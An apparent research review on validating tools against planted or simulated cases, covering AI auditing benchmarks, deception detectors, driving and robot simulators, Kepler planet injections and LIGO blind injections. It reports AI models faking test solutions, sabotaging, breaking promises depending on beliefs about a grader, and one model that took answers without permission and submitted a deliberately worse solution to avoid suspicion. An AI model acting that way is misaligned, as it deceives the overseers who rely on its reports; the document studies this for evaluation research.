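
In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. Honesty steering changes the model's internal activity in a way that should make it more honest. The agent could use ordinary conversation in every case, so the last two tools made it worse at its job.

One of Sheshadri and colleagues' main findings is that tools that did well when tested without the agent often failed to help the agent. They call this a "tool-to-agent gap". To test the tools without the agent, they gave each tool's output to a language model and asked it to guess the behaviour, or asked a model that knew the answer whether the output contained strong evidence.

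Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. When it had to write its own inputs for text completion, it never tried the tool in two-thirds of audits, and its success rate stayed at about 35 per cent. In other audits, the tool distracted the agent. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those false confessions. Agents that read the summaries of earlier conversations questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without the summaries.

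Even a good clue can be hard to interpret. One planted model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into recognisable topics picked out features related to competitive programming, which was the right area, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Such a clue is easier for a judge to recognise as relevant because the judge already knows the answer, which an investigator has to think of. The same tool did help with some models that opposed AI regulation, raising the agent's success from 1 audit in 16 to 8 in 16.

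The tests with an agent are a better guide to choosing a tool, because they are closer to how people will use it. But their results depend on the agent, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A more capable agent might make better use of the same clues.

AuditBench provides little evidence about false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but it rests on five models, and none of the three saboteurs had learned to hide its sabotage. The true detection rate could be as low as 37 per cent and the false-alarm rate as high as 78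 per cent, by the same reasoning used earlier for empty scenes.

### The method of planting matters

With the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across AuditBench's tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. This may be because some methods plant a behaviour more strongly, so it shows more often.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested that explanation. They made 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still gave very different results across these models. One tool, which uses a language model to describe that activity in words, revealed the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained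 directly, but only 16.3 per cent of the time in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. The rate was 10.8 per cent in those directly trained models where the team had mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise.

These results suggest that planted models can make a tool look better than it would on a naturally occurring fault, but planting can also make a tool look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used to plant behaviour often damages a model's ordinary abilities. In one published set, where each model applies a hidden rule to decisions such as whether to buy a car, the models' conversation scores were 85.7 per cent of the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a different method. The logit lens, a tool that translates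 a model's unfinished internal processing into words, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the tool's success correlated with general knowledge at 0.76.

These are only correlations, and the training method may affect both the damage and the tool. Still, a tester can't assume that results from planted models are always too optimistic and then correct them by a fixed amount. It is safer to plant the same behaviour in several ways, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, and to check that each altered model otherwise behaves normally.

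Changing the underlying model can also matter. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a well-known model with a hidden objective, using a different base model and somewhat different training. Two techniques that had sometimes revealed the objective in the original almost never did so in the copy.

### Is planted deception really deception?

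A tester can tell whether a model is peppy from its behaviour alone, but to call a model deceptive, the tester also has to decide what it believes and what it is trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label confidently enough to test a detector of *strategic deception*, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. This kind of deception is especially worrying because a model capable of it might behave well in tests so that its developers release it.

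Some planted deception may be only a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without considering what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be reacting to the name. A detector of strategic deception could reasonably ignore that model, and a detector that catches it might miss a model that plans to deceive.

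Other tests ask the model to act a part. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a Secret Service agent covering up an incident at a secure site under the White House. When the President asks about it, Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a false assurance, but it writes the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and expression. Like an actor speaking false lines, the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. Most of the models that Smith and colleagues asked also described most kinds of MASK prompt as unlikely to occur in real use, so models may also recognise the prompts as tests.

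A prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it then identified itself as Qwen. They found it very difficult, under normal circumstances, to make the model drop this claim, which suggests that it had accepted what it was told. If so, a good lie detector would not flag the claim, but a tester who assumed that the model still believed it was Gemini would label the claim a lie and wrongly count the detector's response as a miss.

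### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues examine five ways around these problems, and consider each of them useful but insufficient.

The most modest aim is to detect *known falsehoods*, statements the model believes are untrue, whatever its motives. Examples should be easier to produce, because a model can state a falsehood without wanting to mislead anyone. But the tester still has to know what the model believes and decide whether a fictional character's lie counts. Such a test would also miss a model that misleads by leaving things out.

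Another way to label deception is to use the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt. But any deception it does not write about gets the label "honest", so a detector that only recognised incriminating words could score perfectly. Smith and colleagues thought that the models of 2025 needed written reasoning for complicated deception, but that later ones might not. There is now some evidence that models do relevant thinking they do not write down. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where it never mentioned one. Awareness of a grader is not deception, but it could be part of it.

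Researchers can also train a known belief into a model, so they can recognise when the model contradicts it. However, training may change what a model does without changing what it believes, so they still have to check that the model holds the belief. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they lose the easiest way of checking.

Højmark and colleagues' method partly meets this objection. They changed what o3 believed about its grader and observed what it did, which is close to the kind of counterfactual test that Smith and colleagues recommend. A fixed reflex to break promises would not have produced the 78-point gap. The gap is good evidence that the model's beliefs about the grader affected its behaviour, but not that it broke the promise in order to make someone believe something false.

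A fourth option is to study deception that occurs without planting, especially by agents, whose actions can contradict their words. Real cases are harder to label, though, because they tend to have more possible explanations. Smith and colleagues also thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 never deceived strategically in natural settings. A strong candidate has since appeared in Anthropic's account, cited by Højmark and colleagues, of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model apparently did this to influence what other people would believe. However, a few such cases cannot establish a detector's sensitivity, and they include only deceptions that somebody noticed.

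The last workaround is to develop a detector on simple deception and hope that it also works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can show this has worked without trustworthy examples of strategic deception to test the detector on, though they do not claim that the approach will fail.

Some later tests avoid much of the problem by making a narrower claim. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses five situations, including a bluffing game and a car sale, in which a model could gain by deceiving but is not told to. The program has all the facts of each situation, so it can assign the labels mechanically. In *AgentDecept* (2026), an automated auditor compares an agent's report to its user with a record of what the agent did. It counts a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user, whatever the agent intended. It does not count an agent as deceptive if the agent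 fails and admits the failure.

These labels are much more reliable, and a detector that passed such a test could be very useful to anyone who relies on an agent's reports. But the labels still don't identify strategic deception, because bluffing may be an accepted part of a game and an agent could mislead its user through carelessness.

### Lie detectors for people

Human lies should be easier to label, because people's beliefs are more stable and researchers can ask volunteers to lie. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of research on software that classifies a person's words as truthful or deceptive. Across 3,653 statistical and AI models tested on 97 datasets, the average accuracy was 74.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. More advanced AI brought little improvement. Large language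 models, mostly used without special training for the task, were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than simple statistical models.

The quality of the truth labels made a larger difference. Loconte and colleagues estimated accuracy for four kinds of label, averaging over the other features of the studies:

| How the researchers decided who was lying | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| They could verify the statements, as with a staged crime | 82.2% |
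| They told people to lie or be truthful, but could not verify what they said | 87.9% |
| They inferred it from plausible evidence, such as a court's decision | 77.0% |
| They inferred it from weak evidence, such as people's impressions | 12.8% |

These estimates are not directly comparable with the 74.4 per cent, which assumes equal numbers of lies and truths. The 12.8 per cent cannot be attributed to poor labels alone. Almost all the studies with such labels used material found online, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the source, as Loconte and colleagues warn.

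The other three rows show that weaker labels can shift accuracy in either direction. If the wrong labels are scattered at random, they make a detector look worse than it is:

apparent accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Here a is the detector's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time would appear right 74 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Wrong labels could make a good detector look worse than it is, but they are unlikely to explain the whole ceiling, since the estimated accuracy was not highest where researchers could verify the truth.

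Labels can also make a detector look better than it is if they coincide with some other difference. One popular collection combines genuine hotel reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones written by paid online workers. A detector could do well on it by distinguishing travellers from paid workers, much as a distress detector could learn to tell two actors apart. About a quarter of the 289 reports in the review used this collection. Instructing volunteers to lie may create a similar problem. Loconte and colleagues suggest that such instructions separate truth from lies more cleanly. That could explain why accuracy was 5.7 points higher with instructed lies than with verifiable statements, which only 36 of the reports used.

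Testing on a different dataset lowered the average estimated accuracy from 81.1 to 76.4 per cent. But in some studies, a detector trained on one kind of lie, such as false opinions, did no better than chance on another, such as false intentions. Only 24 per cent of the models in the review had been tested on independent data.

The review excluded lies by AI models, so its 74.4 per cent is not a forecast for AI deception detectors, but its comparison of datasets suggests how to test them. For example, developers could build a detector using models that lie about their identity, then try it on models that learned to conceal failed tasks through a different kind of training. Szablewski and colleagues' results depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted, so the loss could easily be larger than 4.7 points.

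## What have driving and robotics found when simulated measures were checked on real machines?

Crashes are easier to verify than lies, so engineers who score cars and robots in simulation can check the scores against accident records, or repeat the test on a real machine and compare the results. Some scores have matched real results much more closely than others.

### Counting near misses

At any one road junction, crashes are so rare that engineers may wait years for enough of them to show that a design is dangerous. Near misses are far more common. Engineers often define them by *time to collision*, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction:

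time to collision = distance between the vehicles / speed at which they are closing

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres a second is 12 metres behind one travelling at 5. The gap is closing at 10 metres a second, so the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. If the driver behind slows to 5 metres a second, the gap stops shrinking and there is no longer a time to collision. Two cars three metres apart on a motorway at exactly the same speed also have no time to collision. Driving that close is dangerous, but the measure does not reflect this danger until the car in front brakes.

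The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) describes software that counts near misses, or "conflicts", in simulated traffic. Engineers build a junction in a traffic simulator, and the software tracks every vehicle's position. By default, it counts a conflict when the time to collision is no more than 1.5 seconds and the second vehicle reaches a spot within five seconds of the first one leaving it. Engineers can use it to compare junctions before building them.

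### 83 junctions and their crash records

Researchers modelled 83 junctions with traffic lights in British Columbia to find out whether simulated conflicts predict real crashes. They simulated the morning peak hour five times at each junction and compared the conflicts with at least three years of insurance claims.

Junctions with more conflicts tended to have more crashes, with a rank correlation of 0.46. But ranking the junctions by average daily traffic gave a correlation of 0.79. When the researchers fitted formulas to predict the number of crashes, conflicts accounted for 41 per cent of the variation and traffic for 68 per cent.

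Busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes, so counting conflicts might mostly measure traffic, much as the distress detector in the earlier example mostly measured posture. To separate the two, the researchers looked for junctions with more crashes or more conflicts than their traffic would predict, and found 20 with excess crashes and 12 with excess conflicts. Only one junction was on both lists, whereas two random lists of those lengths would share about three. So there was no sign that the simulation could identify junctions that were unusually dangerous for their traffic, which is what an engineer would most like to know.

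The simulation was at some disadvantage in the comparison because it covered only the morning peak, while the crashes happened at all hours. The researchers also concluded that their method of comparing the two lists was not well suited to the task, partly because conflicts and crashes increased with traffic in different ways.

The simulation also underrepresented conflicts between vehicles whose paths cross, as when a driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic. Such encounters made up 20 per cent of the crashes but only 0.2 per cent of the simulated conflicts. The five-second rule may be part of the reason. A driver who starts to turn, sees an oncoming car and stops has had a near miss, but may not complete the turn for another minute, so the software discards the event.

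The researchers may also have removed some crossing conflicts while repairing the simulator. Simulated cars sometimes drove straight through each other, so the team added rules about giving way. At one junction, the rules reduced these impossible crashes from 28 to 6. Crossing conflicts fell from 22 to 4, though some of them were probably impossible crashes themselves. The researchers suspect the rules also discouraged simulated drivers from making risky turns. If so, the rules made the traffic look more realistic but removed some of the behaviour the measure was supposed to count.

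Later attempts to validate the method at other junctions and with other simulators have also had mixed results.

### Absolute and relative validity

Researchers who study human drivers in simulators distinguish two kinds of validity. A simulator has *absolute validity* if it gives the same values as the road. It has *relative validity* if it puts cases in the same order, or shows the same effect of a change, even if the values differ. Suppose people drive 10 kilometres an hour faster in a simulator than on the road, but slow down by the same amount in both when the lane narrows. The simulator's speeds are wrong, but a road designer could still use the simulator to study how lane width affects speed.

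The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a summary of the validation, reports about 20,000 simulated conflicts for every crash, so a count of conflicts should not be read as a count of crashes. The U.S. Department of Transportation had asked only for relative validity, meaning that the differences between designs, or perhaps just their order, should agree with measurements from real traffic. It did not require the measure to match the number of crashes or conflicts at a particular junction.

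The software did not always meet this lower standard. The Federal Highway Administration also compared 11 pairs of road designs, with mixed results. For example, double roundabouts have a better crash history than diamond interchanges, a common way of connecting a motorway to a local road. In light simulated traffic, the double roundabout had fewer conflicts, 2.0 per 100 vehicles against 4.8, but in heavy traffic it had more, 19.3 against 6.3. In many of the other pairs, one design had fewer conflicts and the other had less serious ones, so the better design depended on which measure the engineer preferred.

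The order can also depend on the simulator. The Federal Highway Administration modelled the same real junctions in four traffic simulators. These are the conflicts counted at two of them during three busy hours of the day:

| Simulator | Junction 1: morning | Midday | Evening | Junction 2: morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISSIM | 85 | 84 | 47 | 181 | 215 | 214 |
| AIMSUN | 271 | 222 | 156 | 997 | 1,107 | 619 |
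| Paramics | 427 | 209 | 118 | 565 | 708 | 485 |
| TEXAS | 2,178 | 1,359 | 878 | 2,242 | 5,173 | 4,652 |

At the first junction, the highest morning count of near misses is about 26 times the lowest, so at least three of the four simulators must be badly wrong about that number. Yet all four rank the three hours the same way, with morning worst and evening best, although VISSIM's morning and midday counts are almost equal. At the second junction, all four rank midday worst but split two against two on whether morning or evening comes next. As with simulated users, even full agreement could have come from a shared mistake.

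### Choosing between two robot controllers

Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *YUBI-Real2Sim*, tested relative validity with robots by checking whether simulated results would show which of two *controllers* was better. Controllers are AI models that turn a robot's camera images into movements. The team filmed three real workspaces and reconstructed them in a simulator. The three tasks for the two-armed robots were to move a cup, put a roll of tape in a box and put a pen in a box. Each controller made 20 attempts on the real robot and 80 in simulation for every task in every workspace.

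In eight of nine comparisons, the same controller did better in simulation and on the real robot, but the simulated success rates were wrong by an average of 31 percentage points. A developer could have relied on the simulation fairly often to choose between two controllers, but would have needed at least some real trials to correct the simulated rates before judging whether the robot would fail one time in ten or four times in ten.

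A simulator can rank two controllers correctly despite large errors if the errors affect both controllers alike. In this simulator, for example, an object sticks to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, so neither controller can let it slip. But if one controller's main advantage were a firmer grip, the simulation would not show it.

In eight of the nine comparisons, the same controller did better in simulation and on the real robot. This is encouraging, since guessing would do that well only 2 per cent of the time. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because they involve only three pairs of controllers, each tried in three workspaces. In the one disagreement, the first controller succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts on the real robot and the second in 7, so a single attempt decided which ranked higher. In simulation, the first succeeded in 30 of 80 attempts and the second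 in 59. The real results are too close to show which controller is better, but they are hard to reconcile with such a large lead for the second.

One of the eight agreements was just as fragile. In one workspace, the controllers succeeded at the tape task in 15 and 14 of 80 simulated attempts. Nishizawa and colleagues then cut a hole in the reconstructed ceiling and changed nothing else. The counts became 1 and 9, which reversed the order. The robot never touches the ceiling, but the ceiling appears in its wide-angle wrist camera images, and the change in those images evidently affected the controllers. Most of the other visual defects the team added also reduced agreement with the real robot from eight comparisons to seven. When the team rebuilt the workspaces from fewer images, the simulation agreed with the real robot in six to eight comparisons.

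A test can also rank controllers correctly while giving only weak evidence that one is better. In the pen task in another workspace, the controllers succeeded in 25 and 1 of 80 attempts, a clear difference. With a larger hole in the ceiling, the figures were 7 and 4. The order was still right, but a difference that small could easily come from chance.

Nishizawa and colleagues also tried to use image quality to predict when the simulated order would be wrong. They made 45 predictions with each of five scoring methods. The best method was right 32 times, but they would have been right 35 times by assuming the simulation was always reliable. The quality scores therefore could not replace checking the simulated order against real attempts.

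### A stunt turn in a parking lot

Within one simulation, some quantities can be accurate and others badly wrong. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a controller for the J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Such manoeuvres might one day help a car to avoid a collision when braking is not enough. The team compared simulated turns with two turns by a real Mini in an open parking lot:

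| | Average of successful simulated turns | First real turn | Second real turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of direction | 181.6° | 179.3° | 170.7° |
| Peak yaw rate (speed of rotation) | 150°/s | 40°/s | 128°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 17.0 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² |
| Peak roll (sideways lean) | 0.25° | 2.6° | 1.9° |

The car turned around both times, within the team's 10-degree tolerance. But it rotated much more slowly than in simulation, especially on the first turn. In a separate set of 98 simulated turns under the conditions used to develop the controller, the peak yaw rate was 208 degrees a second, over five times the 40 measured on the real car's first turn.

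Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute most of the gap to speed, because the simulated car reached 12.8 metres a second and the real one 5.6. If a car follows the same curve more slowly, its yaw rate falls in proportion:

expected yaw rate = 208 × 5.6/12.8 = 91 degrees a second

That explains much of the difference, but the first real turn was less than half as fast as expected and the second was 40 per cent faster than expected. The team concludes that yaw rate carries over from simulation once it is adjusted for speed, but two turns that differ by a factor of three are not enough to establish this.

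The team also reports close agreement on *sideslip*, the angle between where a car points and where it is moving. Sideslip peaked at 88 degrees on the real car and about 85 in simulation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Mini had no sensor for sideslip. The team calculated it from the car's heading by assuming that the car kept moving in nearly the same direction, and on that assumption the sideslip of any car that turns around must pass through 90 degrees.

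The results for acceleration and roll are more informative because they contradict each other. The simulated car had several times the real car's sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of its roll. A real car leans more when the sideways force is greater, so the two simulated values cannot both be right. Chandra Shekar and colleagues came to suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff only after comparing the two cars.

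For safety, the team carried out the real turns only under conditions where the simulation predicted success, so the turns provide no evidence about the simulated failures, which far outnumbered the simulated successes. The controller's developers had reported a success rate of 90 per cent, but it passed only 17 per cent of 1,152 simulated trials under more varied conditions. A quarter of these trials began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, and every trial in that quarter failed, most likely because the car was still settling on its suspension. A real car would not start a manoeuvre this way, so some of these failures may be due more to the simulator than to the controller.

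### When a bad drive gets a pass

A faulty score can reverse a ranking before anyone compares the simulation with reality. The test harness for the J-turn accepted any turn within 25 degrees of a full reversal and counted movement after the controller had handed back control. One combination of settings scored best, with 54 per cent success. Chandra Shekar and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which measured the turn only while the controller was active and required the car to have stopped spinning and sliding by the end. None of the 96 trials with those settings passed, because the car typically turned 158 degrees before coasting through the rest. The harness also marked 73 good turns as failures only because resetting the scene had set off a collision signal.

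Tests of self-driving cars often use an even simpler standard, passing a car if it stays in its lane. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2023) shows two cars that pass this test. One runs a red light, and the other ignores a speed bump and heads towards obstacles at 50 kilometres an hour.

To compare the score with human judgement, Birchler and colleagues asked 50 people to watch simulated drives, on a screen and in virtual reality, and rate their safety from 1 to 5. People rated the drives that passed as safer than the ones that failed, so the score did reflect how safe the drives seemed to them. Adding obstacles made failed drives seem much less safe but did not significantly change the ratings of drives that passed.

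These results don't show how often a typical viewer would call a passing drive unsafe, which a tester would need to know to decide whether to trust the score. The study also used only two kinds of rated test, one with obstacles and one without, so it covers very few of the ways a car can drive badly while staying in its lane.

Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they measure how safe a drive feels rather than the risk of a crash. People felt safer when they could control the car's speed, even though the car still steered itself and sometimes crashed. A passenger might feel calm in a car that has failed to detect a cyclist. Testers can use explicit rules to check whether the car stops at red lights, how fast it drives and how far it stays from obstacles, and use human ratings to find dangers the rules don't cover.

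### The right answer from the wrong part of the image

A car's camera system can also give the right output for a bad reason. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering system that produces the same angle for a real road image and its synthetic copy, but relies on the lane edges in the real image and an artefact in the sky in the synthetic one. A tester who compared only the steering angles would conclude that the synthetic image was a good substitute. *Mechanism parity* means that the system relies on sufficiently similar evidence in both images.

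To find the evidence, a program makes small changes to an image until the system's output shifts by a set amount, such as 0.1 on the steering scale. Among the versions that shift the output far enough, it keeps the one that differs least from the original. The parts of the image that changed most are taken to be the ones that mattered most. The program does the same with the synthetic image, turns each result into a coarse map, and compares the maps square by square:

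mismatch = average of (value in the real map − value in the synthetic map)²

A second version groups the evidence by type of object. If the road matters less and the sky more in the synthetic image, the tester can see that and knows where to look for the fault.

Safaei and colleagues applied the method to ten image generators and three driving systems, which predicted a steering angle, marked the drivable road and marked lane lines. The mismatch in evidence was at best weakly related to how closely the synthetic images resembled the real ones and to how well the outputs agreed. Generators that made more realistic images were therefore not reliably better at preserving what the driving systems used. The team also built a test case with a planted mechanism, similar to the behaviours planted in AI models to test measures of them. The method detected the mechanism, but a comparison of outputs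 did not.

Results that match on the simulated and real images tested may not match on others if the system relies on different features in each. A steering system that relies on the sky in simulation could keep passing there while its real counterpart, which relies on lane markings, fails on a road where they are worn. Similarly, a distress detector that judged avatars by posture and people by their faces might label both correctly in the test, but its score on avatars would be a poor guide to how it handled people whose faces it could not see.

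But different evidence isn't always worse, since a driver can steer equally well by a road's markings or by its kerb. Safaei and colleagues acknowledge that the method for finding the evidence is noisy and sensitive to its settings, and they offer it as a diagnostic tool instead of a safety certificate. Using the mismatch to improve the image generators brought no advantage in this test. The case for mechanism parity would be much stronger if systems with a larger mismatch failed more often on real roads in conditions they had passed in simulation.

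### What 235 studies measured

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that tried to measure or reduce the reality gap in driving. It distinguishes two ways the gap can mislead a tester. A simulation that is easier than reality creates *false confidence*, because the car passes tests it would fail on the road. One that produces failures that do not happen in reality creates *false alarms*, and engineers spend their time fixing faults in the simulator. The J-turn trials that began with an unsettled suspension may have produced false alarms.

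Of the 235 studies, 76 per cent tried to reduce the gap, mainly by making traffic scenes, other road users or sensor data more realistic, and 94 per cent reported some kind of measurement or validation. But only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups, which cover what the sensors detect, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe. A team that makes its camera images more realistic and then measures only the images doesn't know whether the car now brakes at the right moment. Even if the team measures both, it may not know whether the better images caused the better braking.

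Including real equipment does not settle the matter either. Engineers may call a test "hardware in the loop" because it uses the car's actual control computer, but that computer may be receiving entirely simulated camera images. Such a test could provide good evidence about the computer's timing but hardly any about whether the car can detect a pedestrian in the rain. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report which components were real and which were simulated, and choose evidence that suits each claim.

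## How do medicine, astronomy and airport security test instruments on simulated cases?

Astronomers, doctors and airport managers often simulate only one part of an otherwise real setting. They add an artificial planet to a real telescope's data, for example, or send an actor posing as a patient to a real clinic. Driving simulators replace much more, including the road, the traffic and often the car.

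### Artificial planets in real starlight

The final Kepler catalogue began with 34,032 repeating dips in starlight detected by the telescope's software. A second program, the Robovetter, classified 8,054 of them as "objects of interest" and 4,034 of those as planet candidates, according to *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020). To estimate how common planets are, astronomers also need to know how many planets the software missed and how many of the 4,034 are false alarms.

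Astronomers could check whether their software finds known planets, but those tend to be the easy ones to detect. *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in 17 Quarters of Kepler Data* (2016) describes artificial planets as a better test, because researchers can add a very large number of them and know the truth about each one.

The Kepler team added simulated planet signals, which are small dips in a star's brightness, at two points. In *pixel-level* tests, it added the dips to the camera data, so they passed through every later processing stage. Each star received only one artificial planet, so these tests measured average performance. For an earlier catalogue, *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII* (2015) describes simulated planets with orbits of half a day to 500 days and sizes from a quarter of Earth's radius to 20 times it. In *flux-level* tests, the team added dips to the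 finished brightness record, which skipped the early stages but allowed more than 600,000 trials on a single star. Thompson and colleagues report that these trials revealed large differences between stars that the average had hidden.

The team counted false alarms in inverted and scrambled brightness records, which have different weaknesses. Inverting turns a sudden drop caused by an instrument fault into a sudden rise, so the inverted data may lack some of the noise that most resembles a planet. Scrambling keeps the drops but breaks up any that recur at regular intervals.

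Suppose the Robovetter rejects a share E of the false alarms in these altered records. If it rejects the same share in the real data, then:

false alarms accepted = false alarms rejected × (1 − E)/E

As an invented example, suppose E is 98 per cent and the Robovetter rejects 980 detections in the real data as noise and accepts 100 as planets. Then 980 × 0.02/0.98, or 20, of those 100 are false alarms. A program that correctly rejects 98 per cent of the noise can still produce a list that is one-fifth noise if noise far outnumbers planets in the data.

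In the real catalogue, the Robovetter's performance depended heavily on the kind of planet. Thompson and colleagues estimate that more than 98 per cent of candidates with orbits under 100 days are not noise. For weak signals with orbits of 200 to 500 days around roughly Sun-like stars, the Robovetter accepted 76.7 per cent of the artificial planets, and only 50.5 per cent of the candidates in the real data were not noise. This group includes the planets most like Earth. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) explains that near the detection limit, false alarms and real signals get overlapping scores on many of the Robovetter's tests.

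These estimates may be a little optimistic, because the team also used the inverted and scrambled records to set the Robovetter's thresholds. They also don't measure how often the software mistakes a pair of stars for a planet. Two stars that pass in front of each other can produce a dip much like a planet's, and inverting the record turns both kinds of dip into bumps.

### The Big Dog

Gravitational-wave astronomers have used artificial signals to test themselves as well as their software. LIGO, a pair of observatories in the United States, and Virgo, in Italy, look for tiny distortions of space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. In 2010, nobody had detected one directly. The researchers agreed to let a few colleagues secretly add signals to the data, which they called a *blind injection*. The number added was also secret and could be zero. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave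 bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes an earlier round, which was meant to test the researchers' "decision processes" as well as their analysis.

On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded a strong signal, apparently from the direction of Canis Major, so the researchers nicknamed it the Big Dog. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* reports that staff alerted astronomers with other telescopes, who searched for an afterglow. Analysts first put the chance that noise had caused the signal at much less than 1 per cent, and later estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an internal committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish.

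In March 2011, the researchers opened an envelope in a room of about 300 people and learned that the signal was fake. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) explains that the secret team had produced it by moving the detectors' mirrors. The test therefore covered everything from the instrument to the vote.

The analysts had found the signal but seemed to have misread it. They had concluded that two black holes had merged, but the envelope described a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. Within hours, the researchers traced both discrepancies to the software that had created the fake signal. The software used an outdated model of the collision and had a sign error at one detector. Once the researchers allowed for these faults, the analysis gave the right answers. The envelope's description of the signal was wrong, so testers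 who had simply marked the analysts against it would have blamed them for errors in the software.

An earlier blind injection exposed a weakness in the procedure. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that the secret team had added a signal while the ground at one observatory was shaking more than usual. A rule for discarding poor data excluded that period, so the signal didn't appear in the main list of candidates. The analysts had planned to search the discarded periods separately, but somebody revealed the injection before they did, so nobody knows how they would have handled the signal without being told.

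### Did the researchers behave as if it were real?

The researchers knew that the Big Dog might be a fake. A scientist who took part recalls in Nautilus that they "teetered between exhilaration and exhaustion", unsure whether the effort was for nothing. This is a mild form of test recognition. People who suspect a test may work less hard, or take more care because they expect someone to check. But the researchers had a strong reason to treat the signal as real, because it might have been.

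The secrecy relied on members choosing not to look, since the mirror movements left traces in data channels that any member could open. A LIGO document describes the injections as "only blind by convention". That worked for scientists who wanted a fair test, but it would be a poor way to test anyone who gains by passing, including an AI model that can read the files of its own test environment.

A fake signal can also mislead people long after the test. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) ran modern software on old LIGO data from which they had removed every injection on record. The software found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007, with a signal so clear that noise would imitate it about once in 1.2 billion years. Because the signal ended in a suspicious burst of noise, they checked the channels that controlled the mirrors and found that someone had injected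 it. The injection was missing from the public list, and nobody had reported it for 18 years.

In the same work, the modern software was no more sensitive than the old at the threshold where signals can only just be told from noise. A tester who compared the two programs only at that threshold would have called them equal. But at the stricter threshold of one false alarm in 7,000 years, Fong and colleagues estimate that the modern software would detect about 55 times as many signals. This estimate is rough because the Big Dog was the only evidence of how the old software performed at the stricter threshold.

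When a strong signal arrived in September 2015, Michael Landry, who had inserted the 2010 fake, was not allowed to ask whether this one was also fake, according to The Spokesman-Review. He could ask only whether LIGO was in a period when blind injections were possible, and it was not. The signal was the first direct detection of a gravitational wave. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016) describes how researchers later injected similar signals openly and checked that the search recovered them before relying on the result.

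### An electronic finger

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much of the haemoglobin in a person's arteries is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Blood with plenty of oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than blood with little, and the amount of blood in the finger rises and falls with each heartbeat. The device compares the two colours:

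R = (pulsing part of red ÷ steady part of red) / (pulsing part of infrared ÷ steady part of infrared)

It then converts R into a percentage using a calibration curve, which the manufacturer has worked out from measurements on volunteers.

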